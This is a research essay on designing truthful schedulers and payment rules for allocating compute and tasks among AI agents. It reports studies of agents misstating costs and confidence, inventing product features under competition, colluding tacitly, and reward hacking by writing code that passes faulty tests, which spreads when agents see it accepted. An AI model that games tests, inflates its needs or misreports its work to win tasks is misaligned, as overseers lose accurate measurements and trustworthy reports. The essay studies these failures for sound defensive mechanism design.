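Both of these remedies work only if the scheduler can eventually check whether a rejected agent was right. But when only one agent carries out a job, the scheduler can't observe how the others would have done, so it can't score forecasts of their performance.

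This creates a reason to lie even for an adviser that doesn't care who gets the job. *Decision Markets with Good Incentives* (Chen, Kash and colleagues, 2011) gives the example of a manager who will hire whichever of two developers is more likely to finish on time. The current forecasts are 60 per cent for the first developer and 80 per cent for the second. An expert believes the right figures are 70 and 80, and the manager pays for improvements to the forecast for the developer who is hired.

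If the expert is honest, the manager hires the second developer, and the expert earns nothing because they had nothing to add to the forecast for that developer. If the expert instead claims that the second developer has only a 65 per cent chance, the manager hires the first, and the expert collects a reward for correcting the first developer's forecast from 60 to 70 per cent. The manager never discovers the lie because the second developer doesn't do the work.

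Othman and Sandholm showed in 2010 that no scoring rule can guarantee honest forecasts in a market where several experts forecast in turn and the manager always picks the option that looks best. Chen, Kash and colleagues extended the result, proving that honesty can be an expert's only best strategy if and only if every option keeps some chance of being chosen, whatever the experts report. Suppose a manager is choosing between two developers and will certainly reject the second. Two experts who disagree only about the second developer then expect the same payoff from any given forecast, so each could submit the other's forecast without expecting to lose anything.

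When every option has a chance of being chosen, the manager can restore the incentive for honesty by dividing each score by the probability of the choice made. Suppose the manager hires the favourite with probability 0.95 and the other developer with probability 0.05. A score for the unlikely choice counts 20 times as much but arises one time in 20, so the expert's average reward for a forecast no longer depends on who is likely to be hired. With a Brier score, correcting the first forecast from 60 to 70 increases the expert's average reward by 0.01, but lowering the second from 80 to 65 reduces it by 0.0225, so the expert no longer gains by lying.

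In this example, random choice reduces the chance of finishing on time by only half a percentage point, since the manager hires someone who is 10 points less likely to succeed one time in 20. The size of the payments is a larger problem. If the unlikely choice has a probability of 0.001, its score is multiplied by 1,000. Changing a forecast from 0.5 to certainty, and being right, would then earn 250 more units, compared with 0.25 under an ordinary Brier score. As the probability approaches zero, the manager's worst-case loss grows without limit.

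A commit phase violates the theorem's condition because it gives all but one of the agents no chance of getting the work. A scheduler that collects forecasts about every agent and then commits to one therefore can't rely on the forecasts about the agents it rejects. Giving every agent a small chance would fix this, but the scheduler would then no longer be fully committed.

Chen, Kash and colleagues assume that experts don't care which option the manager picks, so their theorem covers advisers but not agents competing to be picked. An agent that forecasts its own success and wants the slot would still gain from exaggerating, so the scheduler would also have to offset that gain.

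Advisers can also be kept truthful without random choice. *Eliciting Social Knowledge for Creditworthiness Assessment* (2021) has them report simultaneously, without seeing one another's reports. Each adviser is then unsure what the others will say and so which option will win, and under certain conditions this uncertainty replaces the deliberate randomness. *Proxy Forecasting to Avoid Stochastic Decision Rules in Decision Markets* (2023) asks for forecasts of something the decision maker will observe whatever it decides. A scheduler could ask how each agent will do on a short shared test, score those forecasts, and give the job to the agent with the best forecast. This works only as well as the test predicts performance on the job.

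A scheduler with one adviser can also pay the adviser a share of the result. *Joint Scoring Rules* (2024) notes that one version of Othman and Sandholm's impossibility result applies only to symmetric scoring rules, which treat all outcomes alike. A payment that is higher for success than for failure isn't symmetric, and it gives the adviser a reason to recommend the option most likely to succeed. *Conditional Forecasts and Proper Scoring Rules for Reliable and Accurate Performative Predictions* (Boeken, Zoeter and Mooij, 2025) shows that adding a suitably scaled proper scoring rule to such a payment can also elicit correct forecasts, provided that forecasts affect the result only through the decision. A candidate for the job would be a poor adviser, since it gets its share of the result only if it recommends itself.

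### Sharing by need

When agents share compute inside one organization, payments may be impractical. The best-known truthful rule without payments is max-min fairness. It starts from an equal share for each agent, gives those that ask for less exactly what they ask for, and divides what is left among the rest.

*Online Learning Demands in Max-min Fairness* (Kandasamy, Sela and colleagues, 2020) illustrates max-min fairness with four users who need 0.10, 0.28, 0.40 and 0.50 of a cluster. An equal share would be 0.25. The first user needs only 0.10 and gets it, which leaves 0.90 for the other three, or 0.30 each. The second needs only 0.28 and gets it. The last two each need more than half of the remaining 0.62, so they get 0.31 each.

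None of the users can gain by lying. The third user would still get 0.31 if it asked for the whole cluster. The second could get 0.30 by asking for more, but it has no use for the extra 0.02. A user that understates its need can only end up with too little.

But a user can sometimes do just as well by exaggerating as by being honest. If the first user asked for 0.25, it would be no worse off, but it would leave 0.15 of the cluster idle while others ran short. The scheduler depends on users not asking for more than they need, even when doing so wouldn't hurt them.

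The rule also depends on needs being limited. An AI agent can often use more compute, for instance to make another attempt at a problem or check its answer again. If all four users always benefit from more, each will honestly ask for everything and get 0.25. Those reports contain no information, so the scheduler might as well divide the cluster equally without asking. Even when needs are limited, the rule doesn't account for how valuable the work is or how likely it is to succeed.

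Users may not know how much of the cluster they need, so Kandasamy, Sela and colleagues let them state a performance target, such as completing 95 per cent of queries on time. After each round, users report how well they did, and the scheduler estimates how much of the cluster each one needs per unit of work. As in VCG-Learn, the scheduler alternates short trial phases with longer stretches that use what it learned. In the longer stretches, it runs max-min fairness on a cautiously high estimate of each user's need, so that users have less reason to exaggerate.

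The simplest case, where results aren't noisy, shows what a scheduler gives up by keeping trials independent of reports. Suppose a user's need could be anything up to the whole cluster. The scheduler could find it with a halving search, trying 0.50 of the cluster first, then 0.25 if that was enough or 0.75 if it wasn't, and so on. Five trials would narrow the need to a range of 1/32 of the cluster. But a user that needs 0.28 could falsely report that 0.50 was too little, and its next trial would then give it 0.75 instead of an inadequate 0.25.

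The scheduler can remove this temptation by trying amounts from a fixed list, whatever the user reports: 0.50, 0.25, 0.75, 0.125, 0.375 and so on. It then takes 31 trials to reach the same precision.

| How the scheduler picks the amounts to try | How waste grows over T rounds | Most a user can gain by lying |
|---|---|---|
| Fixed list, in separate trial phases | √T | Nothing |
| Halving search, in separate trial phases | log T | A fixed amount, however long the run |
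| Continual adjustment in ordinary rounds | Reaches a limit | No guarantee |

Waste here means resources that sat idle while another user needed them. The researchers explain that exact truthfulness requires trial amounts that don't depend on any user's earlier reports, the same separation explore-then-commit provides. But if a user can't gain more than a fixed amount by lying over an entire run, many schedulers would do better to allow that gain and waste less.

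When results are noisy and the scheduler knows little about how performance depends on resources, separate trial phases limit both the waste and the gain from lying to order T^(2/3) over T rounds. Learning from every round reduces the waste to about √T but doesn't guarantee truthfulness. An organization can avoid this tradeoff by measuring load and performance itself and setting the targets centrally. Nobody then has anything to misreport, so the scheduler can learn from every round.

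### Scheduling with virtual accounts

Max-min fairness divides a resource that everyone can use at once. When a single server runs one job at a time, the scheduler instead has to know whose job matters most now. *Non-Monetary Mechanisms for Stochastic Scheduling via Sampled Pairwise Externality Compensation* (Lin, Onyeze et al., 2026) describes several university labs that share a computing cluster. Asking each lab to rate its jobs from 1 to 10 would fail, because a 7 means different things to different labs and a strategic lab would always say 10.

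In one model, every agent receives one new job per round, with a private value. Jobs that the server doesn't run stay in the queue but may expire. Each agent reports how many "high-valued" jobs it has waiting, rather than rating each job. With n agents, a job counts as high-valued if it is in the top 1/n of that agent's own jobs, so with three agents, each should report about a third of its jobs as high-valued. The scheduler picks at random among the agents that report at least one, and the chosen agent runs its most valuable job.

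An agent could claim to have a high-valued job in every round. Suppose there are three agents, and jobs expire immediately if the server doesn't run them. If all three report truthfully, each gets about 23 per cent of the rounds, and the rest go unused because no agent has a high-valued job. If one agent always claims to have one, it gets 70 per cent of the rounds, and each of the others falls to 15 per cent.

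The scheduler limits this with virtual accounts, one for each ordered pair of agents. After every report, it estimates how much the report changed the number of high-valued jobs each other agent can expect to run. It simulates two futures, one with the actual report and one with a report drawn at random as if the agent had followed the rule, and adds the difference to that pair's account. If an agent's account with any other agent falls too low, the scheduler makes the first agent report zero for a while.

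For an agent that follows the rule, the entries average zero, because its rivals' good luck in some rounds offsets their bad luck in others. For the agent that always claims a job, each account falls by about 0.086 per round, so with a limit of 50, it would face its first timeout after roughly 580 rounds. This works even if the agent doesn't care about money or credits, because the penalty is losing the server.

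Lin, Onyeze and colleagues measure success against an agent's "ideal utility", what it would get if the server ran the most valuable 1/n of its jobs. An agent that follows the rule gets at least a certain fraction of this, minus a loss of about √(nT), even if all the other agents conspire against it. With three agents, the fraction is about 70 per cent when unserved jobs expire immediately. It approaches 100 per cent as jobs last longer, because an agent that loses one round can run the same job in a later one. No scheduler could guarantee a higher fraction for every possible set of job values, even with full information.

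This guarantee is useful mainly for long runs, because the loss term shrinks relative to an equal share of the jobs as the run gets longer. Ignoring constants and logarithms, the loss is about 55 jobs in a run of 1,000 rounds, where an equal share is 333. In a run of a million rounds, it is about 1,700 jobs, and an equal share is about 333,000.

This guarantee sets a floor for an agent that follows the rule, and the accounts limit how much others can take from that agent. The guarantee differs from truthfulness because the theorem doesn't establish that following the rule earns more than any other strategy. An agent might still gain by claiming slightly too many jobs while staying above the limit.

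The mechanism also gives every agent an equal claim to the server. In the running example, it would share the slot among A, B and C according to which jobs each values most, even though B produces the most surplus. That suits labs with equal rights to a cluster, but not a scheduler meant to find the best agent and give it the work.

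## Can a shared scheduler of AI agents meet the conditions?

A scheduler that runs coding agents on tasks with automatic tests can come fairly close to meeting the conditions for truthful explore-then-commit. The conditions are harder to meet when agents forecast each task, request budgets or produce results that nobody can check for weeks. Even with coding agents, how close the scheduler comes depends largely on how hard the tests are to cheat, who owns the agents and whether the agents respond to payments.

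### What current schedulers ask agents

Some existing systems use measurements where they could have relied on agents' reports. HIVEMIND bases most of its decisions on the number of active requests, response times, error rates and the provider's rate limits. In Agyemang and colleagues' simulations with ten or more agents, it cut the share of agents that crashed from 72–100 per cent to 0–18 per cent. Agents' claims could still affect its queue, because HIVEMIND offers tools for submitting tasks and setting priorities. An agent with access to them could presumably give its own work a higher priority.

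Other systems depend on reports. In *Inference Auctions*, Harris, Prasad and colleagues (2026) let users bid for faster service from a busy language-model server. Each bid is a user's stated value for moving a request from the back of the queue to the front. The server groups requests that begin with the same text, so that it can reuse its work on the shared part. It serves the groups with the highest average bids first. Within any one batch of requests, VCG payments make it best for users to bid their true value. The server has nothing to explore, since users know what speed is worth to them and the server controls the order. But the guarantee assumes a fixed set of requests, so it doesn't rule out gains from submitting extra ones.

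Routers, which pick an agent for each step of a task, often rely on reports that are easier to distort. The system that Jiang and colleagues audited gives the turn to the agent most confident in its candidate answer. In their main test, the chosen agent then gave an answer different from its candidate in 20.4 per cent of cases. In *Scaling Small Agents Through Strategy Auctions* (2026), agents bid with written plans. The system treats a longer plan as a sign of higher cost, and a jury that includes the bidder scores the plan's value. An agent could improve its bid by leaving out steps or by scoring its own plan generously. *IEMAS* (2026) also runs an auction among agents, but the platform predicts their costs and performance itself.

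*Agora* comes closest to explore-then-commit. By default, it adjusts agents' stated confidence with a correction that its designers fitted on public benchmarks and then froze. Where it can check answers, it can also update the correction after each result. In both modes, an agent's stated confidence in the current task still counts directly towards winning it.

### Four deployments

| Deployment | Can trials ignore reports? | Can the scheduler measure results? | Is there a payment rule that makes honesty best? | Lie left open |
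|---|---|---|---|---|
| Coding agents quote a cost | Yes | Yes, as far as the tests are sound | Yes, critical payments | "The tests pass, so the bug is fixed" |
| Agents forecast success on each task | Yes, but today's forecast is new | Yes, for work that it runs or audits | Only with compensation for being chosen | "I have a 90 per cent chance" when the agent believes 40 |
| Agents request token budgets | Yes | Use, but not need | Not in general | "I need 400,000 tokens" when 200,000 would do |
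| Research agents with delayed checks | Yes | Only weeks later | Only if payment can wait | "The experiment confirmed the hypothesis" |

For coding agents that quote a cost, the scheduler can assign trial tasks at random, run tests that the agents can't see, freeze each agent's pass rate and then use critical payments. Chen and colleagues assume that an agent's cost is the same for every type of job, and a single quote may not be enough when it isn't. Suppose small fixes cost an agent 0.10 and large ones 0.50, the two are equally common, and the critical payments are 0.20 for small fixes and 0.40 for large ones. If the agent honestly states its average cost of 0.30, it loses the small fixes, which would have been profitable, and wins the large ones at a loss of 0.10 each. It would do better to state 0.45 and win nothing. If the scheduler asks for a separate quote for each type of job, honesty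 is optimal again.

An agent's costs vary even when it repeats the same task. *How Do AI Agents Spend Your Money?* ran each agent four times on every problem, and the most expensive run typically used about twice as many tokens as the cheapest. An agent can therefore quote only an average cost, which is good enough if its operator doesn't mind the risk. If tokens are the only cost, the scheduler can meter them instead of asking for quotes. *Can your AI agent be cheaper?* (2026) shows that a cheap probe can predict what a new coding task will cost. Quotes are still useful for costs the scheduler can't observe.

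Explore-then-commit does much less to keep forecasts of individual tasks truthful. The scheduler could use the trials to learn how often an agent succeeds when it reports 0.90, freeze that correction, and then give each task to the agent with the highest corrected forecast. Because the correction is frozen, an agent that was honest in the trials could then report 0.90 on every task, including those where it expects to succeed 40 per cent of the time, without having its forecasts marked down. The forecasting lotteries avoid this by not using the current forecast to assign the current task. If the scheduler must use the current forecast, it needs compensation and audits.

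Forecasts from today's agents may not be worth that trouble. Kaddour and colleagues asked three models to estimate their chance of success before any code existed. Gemini 3 Pro's estimates averaged 99 per cent, but only 22 per cent of its attempts succeeded. The three models scored between 0.53 and 0.64 at telling future successes from failures, where guessing scores 0.5. *Agent psychometrics* (2026) predicts success from the model, the software around it and features of the task, without asking the agent. The method also works for new tasks and new combinations of model and software. But its task features include the correct solution, which a scheduler wouldn't have for a new problem, so it could be less accurate in live use.

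For token budgets, the scheduler could ignore requests and base each agent's limit on what it used in the trials. An agent could then inflate its usage instead of its request. If it needs 200,000 tokens, it can use 400,000 in every trial, perhaps by rereading files, and so get a higher limit for the commit phase. Measuring usage exactly doesn't prevent this, because the agent controls how much it uses. Charging for tokens discourages such waste if the agent values whatever it pays with.

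HIVEMIND's queue puts short jobs first, which gives agents the opposite incentive, to understate their needs. The scheduler could counter this by using each agent's stated need both to set its place in the queue and as its hard limit, so that an agent that asked for too little would run out. But honest agents tend to underestimate their needs, and one run can easily use twice as much as another, so this rule would also stop many honest agents before they finished.

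Research agents pose the hardest problem because their results arrive too late. In the three-agent example, suppose each round lasts an hour and each check takes three weeks, or 504 rounds. The trials end at round 90, but the last results arrive at round 594. If the scheduler rotates the slot among the agents while it waits, it loses an average of 0.10 per round, or about 50 units. If it relies on the agents' own accounts of their trials and C falsely claims perfect results, it loses 0.20 per round, or about 101 units. If the accounts are accurate, it loses nothing. On these numbers, the scheduler should rely on the accounts only if it estimates that the chance of such a lie is below one half.

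Asking other agents to judge the work is a poor substitute for waiting until it can be checked. In 87 per cent of cases, Kaddour and colleagues' three models agreed before execution on whether an attempt would succeed, but only 13 per cent of those shared predictions were correct. The scheduler could hold back payment until the check is complete, but this works only if the agent's operator cares enough now about being paid next month.

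### New models mean new trials

Trial results describe the agents and tasks of the trial phase, so when a provider updates a model or the mix of tasks changes, the scheduler has to run new trials or commit using old data. Suppose updates divide T rounds into J equal cycles, each with its own trials. Regret in each cycle is of order (T/J)^(2/3), so the total is of order J × (T/J)^(2/3) = J^(1/3) × T^(2/3). Compared with one cycle, eight cycles therefore double the regret, and 27 triple it.

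Under Chen and colleagues' default formula, splitting a run of 1,000 rounds with three agents into eight cycles raises the number of trial rounds from 145 to 296, or 37 per cycle. Each agent then has only about 12 trials per cycle, and A comes out ahead of B by chance in roughly three cycles in ten, compared with two in ten after 30 trials.

Keeping old records would save trials. But if the scheduler carries over results from the commit phase, an agent can again gain by winning slots at a loss to improve its record, as it can when the scheduler never stops updating. Results from earlier trial phases don't have this problem, because no report influenced which agents got those trials. A scheduler could safely pool them for as long as the agents stay the same. After a model update, the old results may be a poor guide to the new version, and an estimate based on features of the model and task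 may be a better starting point.

### Agents that watch one another

Repeated cycles also let agents respond to one another's reports. Chen and colleagues' theorem holds the other agents' reports fixed, which is reasonable for a single cycle. Over several cycles, an agent's report may change what its rivals report later, so an honest report is no longer sure to be best.

Suppose A is the best agent for one type of job and B is the best for another. As in the single-cycle example, A can overstate its cost on B's type of job, where A would lose anyway, and so raise B's payment by 91 units over 910 slots. B can return the favour in the next cycle, but an agent that reports honestly gets no such favours. Universal honesty is still an equilibrium, since an agent gains nothing by lying if its rivals will be honest whatever it does. But honesty is no longer the best response to everything rivals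 might do.

Sealed reports only partly solve this, because payments reveal information too. If B knows that its average is 0.60 and receives 0.20 per slot, it can work out that its best rival scored 0.40. The scheduler could make that harder by also hiding each agent's trial average from that agent, but agents then couldn't check that it paid them correctly.

Language models' behavior in such a setting is hard to predict. In *When Agents Lie*, Shi, Zhang and colleagues (2026) had three frontier models play six games of ten rounds each, announcing their moves before making them. The same model could be perfectly honest in one game and break almost all its announcements in another. Some models treated announcements as promises and others did not, and the resulting payoff gaps appeared in the first round and lasted to the end. Similar gaps could appear in a scheduler that mixes agents from several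 providers, even if each model behaves well among copies of itself.

Agents also seem to manipulate simple rules more successfully than complicated ones. *Do Matching Mechanisms Work with LLM Agents?* (2026) gave agents full information about one another's preferences and had them rank possible partners. Under the Boston mechanism, which is easy to manipulate, agents that misreported got partners they preferred. Under a more complicated rule that could also sometimes be manipulated, misreporting often left them worse off. Complexity may therefore make lying less successful for now, but probably only until models get better at working out the rules.

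### Copies and collusion

An operator can enter the same agent many times. *Multi-armed Bandit Algorithm against Strategic Replication* (Shin, Lee and Ok, 2021) proves that under UCB an operator always gains by entering more copies, because UCB explores every entry separately. If there are enough weak entries, regret grows in proportion to the length of the run.

Explore-then-commit with critical payments has the same weakness. Every trial pays 1, so each additional copy of C earns 0.80 × 30 = 24 units from its trials. The copy can state a cost of 1 to ensure it never wins a commit slot. Copies also give an operator more chances to be lucky. If B's average is exact, C needs at least 22 successes in 30 trials to beat B, which has about a 0.8 per cent chance of happening. With ten copies, the chance that at least one reaches 22 is about 8 per cent.

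If each owner had 30 trials to divide among its copies, adding copies would not bring in more trial payments, but luck would matter more. If ten copies of C had three trials each, there would be a 74 per cent chance that at least one succeeded in all three. That copy would have a frozen average of 1.00 and win the whole commit phase. The operator would then earn 273 units, as much as C earned when it invented a perfect record. The scheduler should therefore either accept one entry per owner or pool the results of all the owner's copies.

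Shin and colleagues use a similar idea in an algorithm that keeps learning. It first chooses an owner by the pooled record of all that owner's entries, then chooses among those entries. Owners have no reason to add copies, and if none do, regret grows only with the logarithm of T. Copying may not hurt an owner either, so they suggest a small registration fee to discourage it. The scheduler must know who owns each entry, so an operator could still get around the method by using several accounts.

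Operators can collude without a common owner. *LLM-Agent Interactions on Markets with Information Asymmetries* (2026) reports that language-model agents tend towards tacit collusion, which is coordination without an explicit agreement. This might be especially easy for copies of one model, because they are likely to reason about the rules in the same way.

### What can a scheduler pay an agent?

Critical payments keep an agent honest only if they affect something that shapes its reports. Money can work when an outside operator writes the agent's instructions and keeps the earnings, because the operator then has a reason to choose instructions that produce honest cost reports, even if money doesn't affect the model itself. Inside one company, a transfer between two agents' accounts changes nobody's income, so it may have no effect on what either agent reports.

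Credits for future compute are an alternative, but they work only if agents have later work to spend them on. Limited credits also connect one round to the next. Harris and colleagues point out that a user with a fixed budget may run out too early if it bids its true value in every batch. Their automated bidder therefore multiplies all of a user's values by a common factor, which it adjusts as the budget runs down. Suppose one user values speed at 0.80 but halves its bids, while another values it at 0.50 and has enough credit to bid that in full. The first user bids 0.40 and waits behind the second, although its request is worth more. The bids no longer show whose work is most valuable, even though neither user is trying to deceive the scheduler.

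A developer could also include the payments in the reward it uses to train the agent. Training would then favour the reports that earn the most, which under a truthful mechanism are the honest ones. But few schedulers train the models they use. If the model is fixed, payments can affect its reports only through what it reads, such as its instructions or current balance.

Where agents care only about being chosen, a scheduler can threaten to exclude them instead. *COBRA* (Verma, Saha and colleagues, 2025) studies agents that describe what they offer in each round. Its algorithm uses the other agents' results to predict how well an agent with that description should do, and drops the agent if its own results fall clearly short. If the others are honest, an agent can gain only a limited amount by overstating what it offers. This guarantee requires any two agents with the same true description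 to perform equally well on average. It is also too weak to be useful unless the other agents have done enough similar work, so a specialist with no close rivals could exaggerate for a long time without being detected.

### Penalties that models notice

Agents may ignore an incentive even when the rules are right. Yang, Wang and colleagues (2026) simulated a marketplace in which language models wrote product listings and competed for sales, in *Paying for Honesty Without Knowing the Truth*. Under competitive pressure, the models invented features in 63 to 80 per cent of listings despite an instruction to be honest. The platform couldn't check the listings and saw only complaints, including some that satisfied buyers made by mistake.

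The researchers designed a penalty that lowers a seller's rating, and so its sales, only when complaints exceed the usual level of mistaken complaints. The penalty is harsher for highly rated sellers because buyers are less likely to question what they say. Honest sellers kept all their sales under this penalty, compared with 91 per cent under a flat one. Buyers also suffered less harm, partly because dishonest sellers with low ratings sold less.

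However, the penalty alone barely changed what the models wrote. They became more honest only when the system added a short note after each fall in a seller's rating, with instructions to watch its reputation and sales and reconsider anything that might have reduced them. The note did not mention honesty. When sellers kept it for the rest of the run, the share of added features that were invented fell by 0.57 and 0.62 in the two models that lied most, and by 0.17 and 0.34 in the other two, compared with a group that faced no penalty but received a neutral note at the same times. Explaining the penalty in the instructions worked much less well. The models mentioned it in their reasoning, but about half of the features they added were still false.

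All four models are fairly old, and newer ones may work out the consequences for themselves. If they don't, explore-then-commit gives them few chances to learn. An agent finds out only once per cycle whether its report won, while a seller in this marketplace could see its rating fall after any round. A scheduler may have to tell each agent what its report earned and what other reports would have earned. Yang and colleagues didn't test colluding sellers, which could perhaps agree to exaggerate.

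### Cheating that spreads

The coding deployment relies on tests to measure results, and agents can learn from one another how to cheat on tests. In *Causal Evidence for the Emergence and Spread of Reward Hacking*, Vaid (2026) gave agents programming problems with one faulty test that correct code would fail, and told them not to write code just to pass it. When agents worked alone, 7 per cent did so anyway. Of the agents that saw in the shared record that the system had accepted a teammate's cheat, 94 per cent cheated too.

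Such cheating would corrupt the measurements that explore-then-commit relies on. If one task in five has a faulty test and only C cheats, its pass rate rises from 0.50 to as much as 0.70, and its score then equals B's. Because the scheduler freezes the averages, the error lasts for the whole commit phase. If the cheating spreads to every agent, the ranking may become correct again, but the scheduler's estimates will be too high for all of them.

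Catching cheats isn't enough to stop them from spreading. In one experiment, an AI reviewer rejected 171 of 172 cheats, but 59 of the 172 agents that saw a cheat in the record still cheated. Warnings from honest agents helped most before the record marked a cheat as accepted. After one warning, 20 per cent of agents copied a cheat with no label, but 82 per cent copied one marked as accepted.

A scheduler can reduce the risk by keeping agents from seeing one another's trial work and by starting each task in a new conversation. Agents that had seen an accepted cheat went on to cheat on a second problem in the same conversation at a rate of 70 per cent, compared with 32 per cent for agents that had started with an empty record. When a fresh agent took over with only the first agent's notes, the rates were 39 and 32 per cent respectively. The risk also depends on the model. Claude Opus 5.5 never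 cheated, and it reported the faulty test in all 84 cases where it saw an accepted cheat.

Agents need to understand a payment rule to see that honest cost reports are best for them, but explaining what earns payment may also encourage them to fake the work. In Vaid's results, 30 of 68 agents working alone cheated when their instructions included a sentence saying that code passing the visible tests would be accepted, even though their record was empty. Among agents in teams that also had an empty record but didn't get that sentence, 4 of 68 cheated. The scheduler could explain how stated costs affect payments without revealing how it judges the work.

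### The missing experiment

No published experiment seems to test explore-then-commit directly with language-model agents reporting to the scheduler. The closest is *Do Multi-Agent LLMs Explore Each Other?* (2026), in which language models acted as the scheduler. Each chose between two peers for 50 rounds, in 30 separate runs. The models tended to settle on one peer within the first few rounds, often the worse one, and stay with it. This result is a good reason to put the trial plan in ordinary code, but it doesn't show whether the peers would report honestly.

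A direct test could be fairly cheap, because an agent states its cost only once per run and the results of the work can come from recorded attempts. It could use the case in which B has been unlucky. The experimenters would tell a model playing B that its true cost is 0.10, its true success rate is 0.60 and it succeeded in only 14 of its 30 trials. A has an average of 0.70 and a stated cost of 0.30. The model would then state a cost under one of four rules:

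| Rule after the trials | What B gains by stating zero instead of 0.10 |
|---|---|
| Frozen averages and critical payments | Loses about 30 units |
| Averages and critical payments that update every round | Gains about 77 units |
| Frozen averages and a flat fee of 0.50 per slot | Gains 364 units |
| Random allocation and a fixed payment | Nothing |

Telling the model its true cost and success rate separates lies from honest errors, as *The Confidence Game* did by telling its agent the chance of success. The random rule shows how often models misstate a cost for no reason. The main measurement would be how often B states a cost low enough to beat A (here, below about 0.07), minus the rate under the random rule. With about 120 reports per rule, the experiment would detect a fall from 30 to 15 per cent four times out of five. It should also record total surplus, since a lie that gets a better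 agent chosen may do no harm.

Explore-then-commit would fail the test if models understated their costs about as often with critical payments as with a flat fee. That would mean the theorem's incentives don't affect what the models report. The scheduler would gain very little by freezing the averages and giving up further learning if models understated no more often when the averages kept updating, or if updating produced more surplus despite the lies. A fair comparison of surplus would need many different sets of trial results, because B's unlucky results favour the rule that keeps learning.

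Researchers should also vary the instructions, telling some models to maximize their payments and giving others only an ordinary task and a description of the rule, because earlier experiments mostly told agents what to pursue. *Engineering Simplicity* (2026), which tests four families of models in auctions and matching, includes descriptions of why truthful play is safe, and a similar explanation could be tried here. The model should enter its cost in a separate field to reduce the risk of misreading it. In Albayaydh and Zhao's auctions, llama-4-scout at first looked less truthful than it was because their program had read the wrong number from its answers.

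If models pass this single-cycle test, the next version should run several cycles, let agents see earlier payments, and have one operator control two of the agents. If agents report honestly in the first cycle but claim rising costs in later ones, that would suggest they had learned to cooperate against the scheduler.
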